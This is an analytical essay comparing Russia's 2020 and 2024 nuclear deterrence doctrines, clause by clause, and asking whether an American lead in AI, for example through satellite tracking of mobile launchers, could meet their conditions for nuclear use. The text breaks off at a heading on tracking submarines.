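# Russia's nuclear doctrine of 2020 and 2024, and whether it could cover an American advantage in AI

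## Russia's nuclear documents and the question AI raises

*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is Russia's official public statement of when it might use nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin approved it by Decree 991 on 19 November 2024. It replaced the 2020 text, which he had approved by Decree 355 on 2 June 2020. Neither text mentions artificial intelligence, but both cover missile defence, hypersonic weapons, armed drones and attacks on the systems through which Russia would order a nuclear launch. AI could make several of these more dangerous to Russia. Whether an American lead in AI could meet the published conditions for nuclear use depends on what the lead consists of and what the United States does with it.

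### Retaliation and how an enemy might prevent it

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the consequences look worse than any gain. Under paragraph 12 of the 2024 text, a potential adversary must realise "the inevitability of retaliation". That requires weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and still reach their targets in retaliation, which strategists call a second strike. Submarines at sea, trucks and hardened silos all help missiles survive a first strike.

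A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system, rather than its cities, to prevent a second strike. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, that such an attack only has to leave the victim unable to inflict "unacceptable damage" with certainty. American planners in the Cold War set the threshold for such damage at 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet homeland, and Harold Brown, a US defence secretary, later lowered it to 200. Russian definitions are roughly similar.

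Suppose a state has 1,550 deployed warheads and a first strike destroys 80% of them. The remaining 310 are still well above Brown's figure. If missile defences then stop half of those, 155 arrive, which is below Brown's figure, though that many nuclear explosions would still be intolerable. Since the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russian planners have feared this combination of a strike that destroys much of the arsenal and interceptors that stop the rest. Kaushal and Dolzikova think the American capability is arguably not real, but that the fear is real and has been especially acute since 2017.

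An attacker could also target nuclear command and control, the system a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. Satellites and radars pick up missiles in flight, officers judge whether the warning is genuine, the president decides, and the order travels to the crews. A break at any point could stop retaliation even if every missile were intact. There is also little time to respond, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. States that fear a first strike therefore tend to plan for launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. Russia leaves itself that option in paragraph 19(a), under which "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against its territory is enough to make nuclear use possible.

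Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. In a 2019 article that Kaushal and Dolzikova summarise, Major General Andrei Sterlin of the Russian General Staff and two co-authors called it a "substructure" because every lesser form of pressure between nuclear powers depends on it. If one side loses its second-strike capability, both have reason to strike first. The stronger side may hope to limit damage to itself, and the weaker one may have to use its weapons before it loses them.

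Russian officials often use "strategic stability" more broadly, to mean the whole military and political balance, including conventional precision weapons, weapons in space and the enlargement of NATO. The *Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014) partly reflects this usage. Its list of dangers includes missile defences "undermining global stability" and hostile uses of information technology that threaten "global and regional stability". In the narrow sense, an American lead in AI upsets stability only if it gives somebody a reason to strike first, whereas in the broad sense it may do so just by making the United States much stronger. So a Russian official who complains that AI harms strategic stability is not necessarily claiming that Russia could no longer retaliate.

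### The end of New START

The New START treaty maintained part of this balance by capping Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, broadly those on weapons of intercontinental range. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it ended on 5 February 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia, 2026).

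*The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's central limits for another year, though without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States did not formally reply. Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. This promise is unilateral, and no agreed limit now binds the strategic weapons of either country.

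Without the cap, a Russia worried about counterforce may add warheads to make up for those it expects to lose, but it can no longer count on a limit on the number of American warheads aimed at its arsenal.

Diplomacy had not filled the gap by late November 2026. Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. But the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said of the same meeting that he saw no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). Before the meeting, the three governments had discussed a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to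 a newspaper report relayed in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Such a commitment would apply to AI in each state's own nuclear forces, but not obviously to AI that one state uses to find or blind another's forces.

### The documents

Russia publishes its nuclear policy in two kinds of document. The military doctrine covers all of armed defence, and its 2014 version sets out the conditions for nuclear use in a single paragraph. The Fundamentals cover only nuclear deterrence. Both rank below the constitution and federal law, and the military doctrine also draws on the National Security Strategy, a broader document on Russia's interests and the dangers to them.

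The Russian Federation's *Military Doctrine* (2010) raised the threshold for nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression from situations "critical to the national security" of Russia, the standard in the 2000 doctrine, to a threat to the existence of the state. The government also adopted a separate nuclear policy in 2010 and kept it secret.

Putin approved a new military doctrine on 25 December 2014, ten months into the conflict with Ukraine. Some experts had expected it to loosen the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Dvorkin (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons in Russia's Amended Military Doctrine*, judged their concern premature, and paragraph 27 does keep the condition that the state's "very existence" be under threat.

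The 2020 text replaced a policy from 2010 and was the first of its kind that Russia published, according to TASS's *Putin approves Nuclear Deterrence Policy Framework*. Because the 2010 policy was secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2020 text was new. *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), a translation by the American research organisation CNA, shows the existence test still in place, now alongside a list of specific circumstances that make nuclear use possible. In 2024 Putin widened that list and replaced the existence test with one of a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

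Russia has not updated its 2014 military doctrine to match the 2024 text, so two documents in force set different thresholds for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The 2024 text is the better guide to current policy because it is later and more specific.

By early December 2026, Russia had replaced neither its 2014 military doctrine nor its 2024 nuclear policy. RSI's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022), an American military handbook, recorded no new doctrine since 2014, and Russia Matters' *Russian Strategic Documents* lists no nuclear policy after 2024's. Савенко's *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия* (2026) still treated the 2024 text as current on 2 December 2026. An official named Shevtsov said that a new edition of the National Security Strategy, which ranks above both documents, would be ready in 2027, according to РИА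 Новости's *В Совбезе рассказали о подготовке новой редакции стратегии безопасности* (2026). A new military doctrine could well follow, though he announced none.

### Public words and war plans

All of these texts except the secret policy of 2010 are declaratory policy, meaning what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. The General Staff draws up war plans in secret, and these set targets, numbers of weapons and timing. Paragraph 28 of the 2014 doctrine refers to a separate Defence Plan that governs what the armed forces would actually do.

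The public text is deliberately vague. Paragraph 16(c) of the 2024 text makes it a principle of deterrence to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use. Paragraph 19 lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. Meeting one does not oblige the president to act, and paragraph 20 leaves the decision to him.

Moscow's declared nuclear policy has differed from its plans before. The Soviet Union professed a policy of no first use while it kept options for using tactical nuclear weapons. Russian military writing since then has described a graded scheme that does not appear in the Fundamentals. Kaushal and Dolzikova reproduce the scheme, which calls for conventional strikes in a local war, single or grouped strikes with shorter-range nuclear weapons in a regional war, and mass nuclear use only at the highest level.

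Russia's published doctrine has some value as evidence. A state that wants to frighten an opponent with limited nuclear strikes has to let the opponent know that it has such options, and some scholars argued before 2020 that Russia's high published threshold for nuclear use was evidence against such a plan. Kaushal and Dolzikova add that a state unsure of its second strike has reason to keep its published threshold high, because a limited nuclear strike could provoke the disarming attack it fears. On that reasoning, a growing American advantage would make Moscow more careful in what it threatens. The 2024 revision instead lowered the published threshold, so I doubt that fear for the second strike explains it by itself.

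*Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd 2026) reports that Ian Anthony of the Swedish defence research agency FOI expects Russia to release official documents to create uncertainty and division in the West. The 2024 text is therefore good evidence of what the Kremlin wants its adversaries to believe, but weaker evidence of what a Russian president would do.

### From danger to nuclear use

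Russian documents rank hostile developments by how close they are to war. The mildest is a military danger, which the Foreign Ministry translates as "military risk". The 2014 doctrine defines it as a situation that can lead to a military threat under certain conditions. A military threat is more serious and involves "a real possibility of an outbreak of a military conflict", with one side highly ready to use force. Next comes aggression, the attack itself. Nuclear use is at the top and requires both one of the five conditions in paragraph 19 of the 2024 text and a decision by the president.

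Each level calls for a different response. Paragraph 15 of the 2024 text lists military dangers that nuclear deterrence should "neutralize". Deterrence in this sense means keeping forces ready and making sure that others know it, and it goes on all the time, in peace as well as war. An entry on the list therefore doesn't justify firing a weapon. The 2014 doctrine likewise directs the government to deal with dangers by political, diplomatic and other non-military means where it can.

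The doctrine treats hypersonic weapons differently depending on what an adversary does with them. Possessing and deploying them creates a military danger under paragraph 15(b), while launching them in mass across the Russian border, along with other aircraft and missiles, meets a condition for nuclear use under paragraph 19(e).

Technological superiority also has a place in this scheme, but a low one. Paragraph 21(l) of the 2014 doctrine commits Russia to resist attempts by other states "to achieve military superiority" through missile defences, weapons in space or conventional precision weapons. This is the closest the doctrine comes to describing a rival's technological lead, and it appears among the tasks of preventing war. The paragraph does not list AI as a route to superiority.

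The ladder is less clearly defined near the top. Neither the 2014 doctrine's list of terms nor the 2024 text defines aggression. The 2014 doctrine does treat any use of military force against a member of the Union State of Russia and Belarus as aggression, which suggests that the term mainly means armed attack and leaves it unclear whether a purely digital attack would count. Nuclear use also does not always require aggression. The word appears in only one of the 2024 text's five conditions for nuclear use, paragraph 19(d), on conventional attack. The command clause, paragraph 19(c), requires only "actions by an adversary" against infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Yet the 2014 doctrine classes interference with nuclear forces and missile warning systems as a military threat, one rung below aggression. The severity of the interference might explain the difference,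 but no Russian document explains where the line falls.

### Three forms of the question

An AI-enabled strategic advantage is a superiority gained through AI that is large enough to change what one nuclear power can do to another. Its place on the Russian ladder would depend on how the United States used it, and three cases need separate treatment.

In one case, the United States has the advantage in peacetime and attacks nobody. Its AI systems might design better weapons, speed up military planning or search satellite images for Russian missile launchers. Nothing has crossed a border or stopped working in Russia. The questions are whether possessing the advantage can by itself amount to more than a military danger, and whether Russia might act on its fears even if no published condition applied.

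In another case, a state that America backs attacks Russia with the help of AI. For example, Ukraine might strike deep inside Russia with drones that rely on American software or intelligence. An attack has plainly occurred, but it is unclear whether American help makes the United States a party to it under the joint-attack clause, paragraph 11 of the 2024 text, and whether the damage could amount to the critical threat that paragraph 19(d) requires.

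The most serious case is the use of AI against Russia's nuclear forces or their command. AI could guide missiles to mobile launchers, break into communications, or feed false data to the early-warning system. The command clause fits this case most closely, and it is not limited to physical attack. But it concerns actions that affect infrastructure, and an AI system that secretly tracks every launcher without damaging any may leave Russia just as unable to retaliate.

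## What changed between the 2020 and 2024 texts

The 2024 text keeps the structure and much of the wording of the 2020 text. Both have four parts, which cover general provisions, the essence of nuclear deterrence, the conditions for nuclear use and the duties of state bodies. The fourth part is identical in the two Russian versions, and the first has only small edits. Russia rewrote the second and third parts. It widened the range of states it sets out to deter, lengthened the list of military dangers, added a fifth condition for nuclear use and replaced the test for a nuclear response to conventional attack.

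The table compares the main provisions, with paragraph numbers in brackets. The 2020 wording comes from CNA's translation and the 2024 wording from the Foreign Ministry's English version.

| Subject | 2020 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Role of nuclear weapons | "exclusively as a means of deterrence" (5) | "as a means of deterrence" (5) |
| Treaties in the legal basis | Treaties on "defense and arms control" (6) | "international treaties", with no field named (6) |
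| States that Russia deters | Adversaries with weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces (13) | The same, plus states that provide territory or resources for aggression (9) |
| Attack by one member of an alliance | No provision | Aggression by the alliance "as a whole" (10) |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's help | No provision | "their joint attack" (11) |
| Military dangers | Six (12) | Ten (15) |
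| Drones among the dangers | "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" (12b) | "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes" (15b) |
| Arms control as a principle | "compliance with international arms control obligations" (15a) | No such principle |
| Size of the nuclear forces | "minimally sufficient" (15f) | "sufficient" (16e) |
| Condition: ballistic missiles | Reliable information of a launch against Russia or its allies (19a) | Unchanged in Russian (19a) |
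| Condition: weapons of mass destruction | Use against the territory of Russia or its allies (19b) | The same, plus use against Russian forces and facilities abroad (19b) |
| Condition: nuclear command | Disablement "could lead to the disruption of retaliatory actions" (19c) | Disablement "would disrupt response actions"; unchanged in Russian (19c) |
| Condition: conventional attack | On Russia, "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" (17, 19d) | On Russia or Belarus, with "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity" (18, 19d) |
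| Condition: massive air attack | No provision | Aircraft, missiles or drones launched in mass and crossing the border (19e) |

### Whom Russia deters

Paragraph 13 of the 2020 text directed nuclear deterrence at states and coalitions that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have either weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces. Paragraph 9 of the 2024 text repeats this and adds states that offer their territory, airspace, waters or resources for aggression against Russia. The addition reworks paragraph 14 of the 2020 text, under which Russia took into account the missiles, drones, missile defences and warning systems that an adversary placed in other countries. The new provision makes the host country itself a target of deterrence. The decree names no countries, but Kommersant (2024), a Moscow newspaper, took it to mean NATO and Ukraine.

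Paragraphs 10 and 11 have no counterpart in the 2020 text. Under paragraph 10, aggression by one member of a military coalition counts as aggression by all of it. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, asked six Russian experts about the new text soon after its publication. One of them, Oleg Krivolapov, thinks that because of paragraph 10, a NATO country that sent troops to fight Russia could no longer present this as its own initiative, separate from the alliance.

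The joint-attack clause in paragraph 11 has older precedents. In 1995 Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Liang and Mutalov (2024), in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, point out that it made an exception for a state that attacked "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state". Minic (2025), in *Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, a study for the French institute Ifri, finds similar language in the military doctrines of 1993 and 2000. The 2024 wording goes further, because a nuclear state can give "support" without being an ally or fighting.

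Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, calls the joint-attack clause a new potential trigger for a nuclear response. The clause, which appears in the section on deterrence, only defines who counts as an attacker. Nuclear use still requires one of the conditions in paragraph 19. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, ignored this requirement on the day the doctrine was published. According to Kommersant, he wrote that the use of NATO missiles deep inside Russia could now count as an attack by the bloc, and that Russia would then have the right to strike Kyiv and NATO's main facilities with weapons of mass destruction.

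### From six dangers to ten

The new entries on the list of military dangers are new or expanding alliances that bring their infrastructure up to Russia's borders, attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities, and large exercises near the borders. Krivolapov connects the isolation of territory with Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, and the hazardous facilities with nuclear and hydroelectric power stations. Pyotr Topychkanov, another RIAC expert, notes that some of the dangers already existed in 2024. The entry on hazardous facilities is odd in a list of mere dangers, since an enemy that destroyed a nuclear power station would already have attacked Russia.

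The drafters also edited five of the six older entries. The entry on forces near Russia's borders now includes the infrastructure that supports nuclear delivery systems, and the entry on proliferation covers all weapons of mass destruction instead of only nuclear ones. The entry on space now lists anti-satellite weapons alongside missile defences and strike systems. *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Taranov, 2024), an analysis for the American Jamestown Foundation, lists anti-satellite weapons among the dangers that Russia carried over from 2020, but they do not appear in the 2020 text. The entry on possession of weapons of mass destruction became narrower. In 2020 it referred to "states" that could use such weapons against Russia or its allies, and in 2024 it refers only to a potential adversary.

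In 2020, the entry on advanced weapons, now paragraph 15(b), covered the deployment of missile defences, precision weapons, hypersonic weapons and armed aerial drones. It now covers "possession and deployment", which could include weapons that have not yet been deployed, although the "and" leaves it unclear whether possession alone is enough. The 2024 text also removes "aerial" from the description of drones and adds "of various basing modes", so the entry now covers armed ground and naval drones as well as aircraft.

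Neither text contains the words "artificial intelligence" or "cyber". The nearest listed item is unmanned combat vehicles, but these can be steered remotely without AI, and the entry covers the weapon, not the software that might plan its route or pick its target. The texts mention information only as one of Russia's own policy instruments and as information warning of an attack.

### The conditions for use

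The condition on ballistic missiles, paragraph 19(a), did not change, but Ukraine's use of American ATACMS missiles in November 2024 raised the question of how literally to take it. ATACMS is a ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres, according to *ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk*, an explainer from Stanford's CISAC. On a literal reading, a single launch at a Russian ammunition depot could meet the condition. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), rejects that reading. It argues that Russian thinking about retaliation for missile launches has for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leadership, and that Ukraine had only a limited number of fairly short-range missiles.

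Paragraph 19(b), on weapons of mass destruction, now extends to Russian forces and facilities outside Russia. Krivolapov thinks this refers to the Russian forces then in Syria and to warships at sea, and that it is meant to deter an enemy from escalating with a limited nuclear strike on them. PISM also connects it with Russian troops in Ukraine.

The fifth condition, paragraph 19(e), is entirely new. It requires reliable data that an enemy has launched aircraft, missiles or drones on a massive scale and that they have crossed the Russian border. Crossing the border is a definite event, but the text gives no number for "massive". Krivolapov says the Russian leadership will decide according to circumstances what counts as massive and which targets would justify a nuclear response. Dmitri Trenin, another of RIAC's experts, considers a massive attack enough, whatever the capabilities of the weapons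 involved. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, adds that some recent events could already have served as a pretext, though Russia had not invoked the condition.

The biggest change is to the condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2020 text required the attack to threaten the state's existence, while the 2024 text requires a critical threat to sovereignty, territorial integrity or both, and does not define "critical". Grajewski gives the example of Kursk, the Russian region that Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. Its seizure would violate Russia's territorial integrity and could meet the new condition, but it would not come close to ending the Russian state.

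Paragraph 4 of both texts lists protecting sovereignty and territorial integrity as a general purpose of nuclear policy. Before the 2024 text, Putin and other officials had also cited them as grounds for nuclear use, although the 2020 text did not include them in its conditions. In *New Principles of Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* (Russia Matters), Simon Saradzhyan counted at least 11 such statements about territorial integrity and 12 about sovereignty since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He took them as preparation for the change.

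The 2024 text allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack on Belarus, but not on any other ally. The 2020 text allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the target was Russia itself, though it already allowed one if Russia's allies were attacked with ballistic missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

The new test also resembles Western formulas, as Kommersant pointed out. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) contrasts the Russian text with the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review, which reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" in defence of the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. "Vital interests" is no more precise than "critical threat", and the American policy was vaguer overall because it had no list of conditions.

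### The command clause in Russian

The English versions suggest that Russia tightened the command clause, paragraph 19(c). In CNA's translation of the 2020 text, the loss of critical facilities "could lead to" the disruption of a nuclear response. In the Foreign Ministry's version of the 2024 text, it "would disrupt" one. The 2024 wording covers far fewer kinds of damage, because it leaves out those that only might disrupt a response.

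The Russian originals of Decree 355 and the 2024 text both use the phrase *privedet k sryvu*, "will lead to the disruption", in otherwise identical sentences. The difference in the English wording therefore comes from the translators, and CNA's "could" is the less accurate choice. Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), from the US Naval War College, prints the 2024 original beside a new translation.

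Translators also disagree about what the adversary has to do. The Russian noun is *vozdeystvie*, which means an action on something or an effect on it. The Foreign Ministry translates it as "actions by an adversary affecting" the infrastructure, the Russia Maritime Studies Institute as "a strike", and the version in Russia Matters as "attack". Someone who read only "strike" would probably think the clause covers only physical force, but the Russian has no such limit. The Foreign Ministry's "infrastructure" is a loose translation of *obyekty*, which means facilities or sites.

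### Smaller edits

The 2020 text described nuclear weapons as "exclusively" a means of deterrence, and the 2024 text drops that word. Taranov sees the omission as part of a move towards offensive deterrence, in which a state uses nuclear threats to support its own attacks and to keep outsiders from helping the victim. Kommersant also noted the omission but described the approach as otherwise unchanged. The edit removes an obstacle to giving the weapons a second purpose, but no paragraph gives them one, and paragraph 5 still calls nuclear use an "extreme and compelled measure".

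The 2020 text listed compliance with arms control obligations first among its principles of deterrence, and the 2024 text drops it from the list. Paragraph 6 also no longer mentions arms control, although Dmitry Stefanovich, another of RIAC's experts, notes that it still mentions international treaties and the norms of international law. By November 2024 Russia had already suspended New START and withdrawn its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, so the deletion made the text match Russia's conduct.

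Russia now aims to keep nuclear forces "sufficient" for their tasks, whereas the 2020 text said "minimally sufficient". The practical effect is hard to judge, because paragraph 4 already used "sufficient" alone in 2020 and neither text gives a number of warheads. Still, a government that expected to enlarge its arsenal after New START would have had a reason to remove "minimally".

The 2024 text also adds the principle of central command over the use of nuclear weapons, "including those located outside the territory" of Russia. This would cover the weapons that Russia says it has placed in Belarus. Grajewski compares the arrangement to NATO's, under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in five European countries and retains control of them. Uncertainty about the time, place and scale of nuclear use was already a principle in paragraph 15(d) of the 2020 text, although Taranov counts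 it as new.

### How the revision came about

In 2023 Sergey Karaganov, a Moscow foreign policy scholar, called for Russia to lower its nuclear threshold. Putin answered him publicly on 5 October 2023. According to Minic, Putin named two grounds for using nuclear weapons (a nuclear attack on Russia and a threat to the existence of the state) and said he saw "no need" to change the doctrine. But on 25 September 2024, according to Interfax, Putin said that specialists from the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the staff of the Security Council and other agencies had spent the past year studying whether to adjust it. By that account, the review began at about the time he rejected Karaganov's proposal.

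Putin first mentioned a possible revision on 7 June 2024, about a week after the United States let Ukraine use American weapons against targets in Russia near Kharkiv. He raised it again on 20 June, as Washington extended that permission to the rest of the border. Minic thinks that French talk of sending troops to Ukraine and the Ukrainian advance into Kursk also hastened the revision. He traces much of the content to Russian officers, who had argued in military journals since 2022 that the 2020 text no longer suited a war in which the West fought Russia through its neighbours. On 1 September the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia would change the doctrine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Putin suggests changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine*.

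Putin previewed the changes on 25 September at a meeting of the Security Council's permanent conference on nuclear deterrence. TASS reported that the conference had not met for more than a year and that its meetings were normally closed. This time Putin gave part of his speech in public. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the meeting was held in the evening in Moscow, as the American working day was starting, and considered the timing an obvious bid for American attention.

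In his speech, Putin announced the joint-attack clause, the condition on massive air attack, the protection of Belarus and the new test for conventional attack. The published text went further in several places. In the passage that Liang and Mutalov quote, Putin spoke of "a critical threat to our sovereignty", and territorial integrity appeared only in the decree. Kommersant observed that the public part of the speech also left out the extension of paragraph 19(b) to forces abroad. According to Krivolapov, outsiders also first saw paragraph 10 and the new dangers in November.

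On 17 November American media reported that Joe Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles deep into Russia. Putin signed the decree two days later. The same day, Russia's Defence Ministry said that Ukraine had fired six of the missiles at a military site in the Bryansk region and that Russian air defences had shot down five.

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, gave two explanations that don't fit together well. Asked about the American decision, he said that the updates were "published in a timely manner" and that Putin had already described them as nearly ready, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. But according to Kommersant, he also told reporters that the use of American weapons against Russia was the clearest example of the new reality that made an update necessary. The decision, reported on 17 November, can't have produced changes that Putin had announced eight weeks earlier, though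 it could have determined the day he signed them. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thought that Moscow had chosen the date to show its disapproval. Grajewski suggests that Moscow may have rushed the release.

### Whether the threshold fell

Most analysts who compared the two texts agreed that the published threshold had fallen. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian lieutenant general, told Kommersant that it had fallen significantly. PISM and the German researcher Alexander Graef reached the same conclusion about the wording. Prokhor Tebin, one of RIAC's experts, agreed but described the change as restrained and responsible. Before the decree, a RIAC article predicted that the new edition would not differ in substance. That prediction is hard to defend because the 2024 text added territorial integrity to the test.

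Analysts agree less on whether Russia's actual policy changed. Minic treats the revision as a return to 1993–2003, when Russia's conventional forces were weak and its doctrine relied heavily on nuclear weapons. Russian military writers of the time took the "critical" situations in the 2000 doctrine to include an imminent threat of losing independence, sovereignty and territorial integrity. On this reading, Russia raised its threshold for nuclear use in 2010, when it felt stronger, and lowered it again after the war in Ukraine damaged its army and exposed the limits of its conventional missiles.

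Grajewski uses some of the same history to argue that little changed. She sees a strong possibility that the secret policies before 2020 contained similar language, and cites a Security Council source who described the main condition in the 2010 version as a threat of losing sovereignty and territorial integrity. If that is right, the high public threshold of 2010 never fully described Russian policy, and in 2024 Putin published something close to what had long been secret. She may be right, but the evidence is one source's summary. Losing sovereignty is close to ceasing to exist as a state, so the secret 2010 condition may have been stricter than the 2024 text's "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory.

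Russia's arsenal and war games also suggest continuity. William Alberque, a former director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued in Breaking Defense (2024) that the old threshold had never matched an arsenal that includes nuclear weapons designed for fighting wars, and that it hindered Putin's threats over Ukraine. Saradzhyan adds that Russian war games had for years included nuclear responses to threats against the country's territory. Both points suggest that the revision brought the published doctrine closer to existing practice. If so, the revision is less alarming because it reflects plans Russia already had, but it is also a more believable account of those plans.

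Russia Matters reports that Ryabkov indicated the 2014 military doctrine, which sets a stricter test for nuclear use, ranks above the Fundamentals. No Russian official appears to have used this ranking to play down the 2024 text. On the day the text was published, a reporter asked Peskov about a nuclear response to Ukrainian missile strikes, and he cited the new test.

Few early analysts thought nuclear war had become more likely in the short term. The White House said it had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture, meaning the state of its forces. Matthew Bunn of Harvard saw no increase in the short-term risk but a slight increase in the long-term risk, which he attributed to American support for deep strikes and the hostility this was feeding on both sides. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found the document so broad that Russia might as well have published a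 single page allowing the president to use nuclear weapons whenever he thought it necessary. Boris Bondarev, a Russian diplomat who resigned over the invasion, told The Moscow Times that "no one will recall any doctrine" if it came to a nuclear decision.

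## How an AI advantage could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate

The size of the American lead in AI is a poor measure of the danger to Russia's ability to retaliate, because a country can have the best AI models and still not know where Russia's mobile missile launchers are.

### From better models to better weapons

A general lead means that American companies have more capable models and do research faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the claim that such a lead would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one state take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. They question whether even the first state with AI that matches human experts in every cognitive field would dominate the rest.

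Most military uses of AI have little to do with nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with nuclear applications a lower priority. It has used AI to support analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Software that keeps army trucks supplied with spare parts, for example, strengthens the United States without threatening Russia's missiles. The uses that could affect retaliation are those that help an attacker find nuclear weapons, destroy them before launch, intercept those that are launched, or disrupt the command system, for instance through AI-enabled cyberattack.

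A general AI lead could still matter indirectly, by making such weapons cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the fullest version of this argument. A disarming strike would have to suppress launch on warning, destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented such a strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the arms race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same. Pimpale suggests that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

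The financial accounts that Pimpale cites make a tenfold cut in costs look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and production and launches 31–51%. If AI reduced the first two categories to zero, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by 70–80%. Pimpale replies that the price of purchased parts is largely engineering labour. Pimpale's example is a star tracker, a sensor that determines which way a satellite is pointing, which can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. This argument is plausible for instruments made in small numbers, but less so for propellant and test stands.

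### Finding mobile launchers

Russia carries many of its land-based missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and disperse. To find them, an attacker would rely heavily on satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which produces images at night and through cloud. A single image may show a shape that could be a launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy. AI software can compare the image with earlier ones, intercepted radio signals and the usual routes from each base, rank the likeliest locations, and direct the next satellite to look there. AI helps mainly because it can combine far more data than human analysts could examine in time.

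An attacker also has to know where the launcher will be when the weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could go up to 20 kilometres in any direction during the half hour a missile takes to arrive from the United States, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path would cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search further. Even so, the attacker must either keep watching the launcher and update the weapon's target in flight, or destroy a wide area with large warheads. Kaushal and Dolzikova point out that the United States has improved the fuzes on its smaller submarine warheads so that they can destroy silos, which frees its larger ones for mobile missiles whose position is less certain.

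The way Russia operates its mobile missiles makes them somewhat easier to find. According to Kaushal and Dolzikova, strategic missiles usually fire from prepared sites, many of which an adversary probably knows. Sending the launchers out early in a crisis could look like preparation for war, but launchers that remain at their bases are easy targets.

According to a RAND study described in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), even a modest improvement in combining data on an enemy's missiles could substantially undermine that enemy's sense of security. A government cannot easily measure how well its rival tracks its launchers, so it may assume the worst.

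The best recent evidence on hunting launchers comes from Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military, had smuggled attack drones into the country, and faced an enemy without nuclear weapons, yet by its own count about two thirds of the launchers survived. Russia is much larger, and an attacker could not spend days hunting its launchers before Russia responded.

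### Tracking submarines

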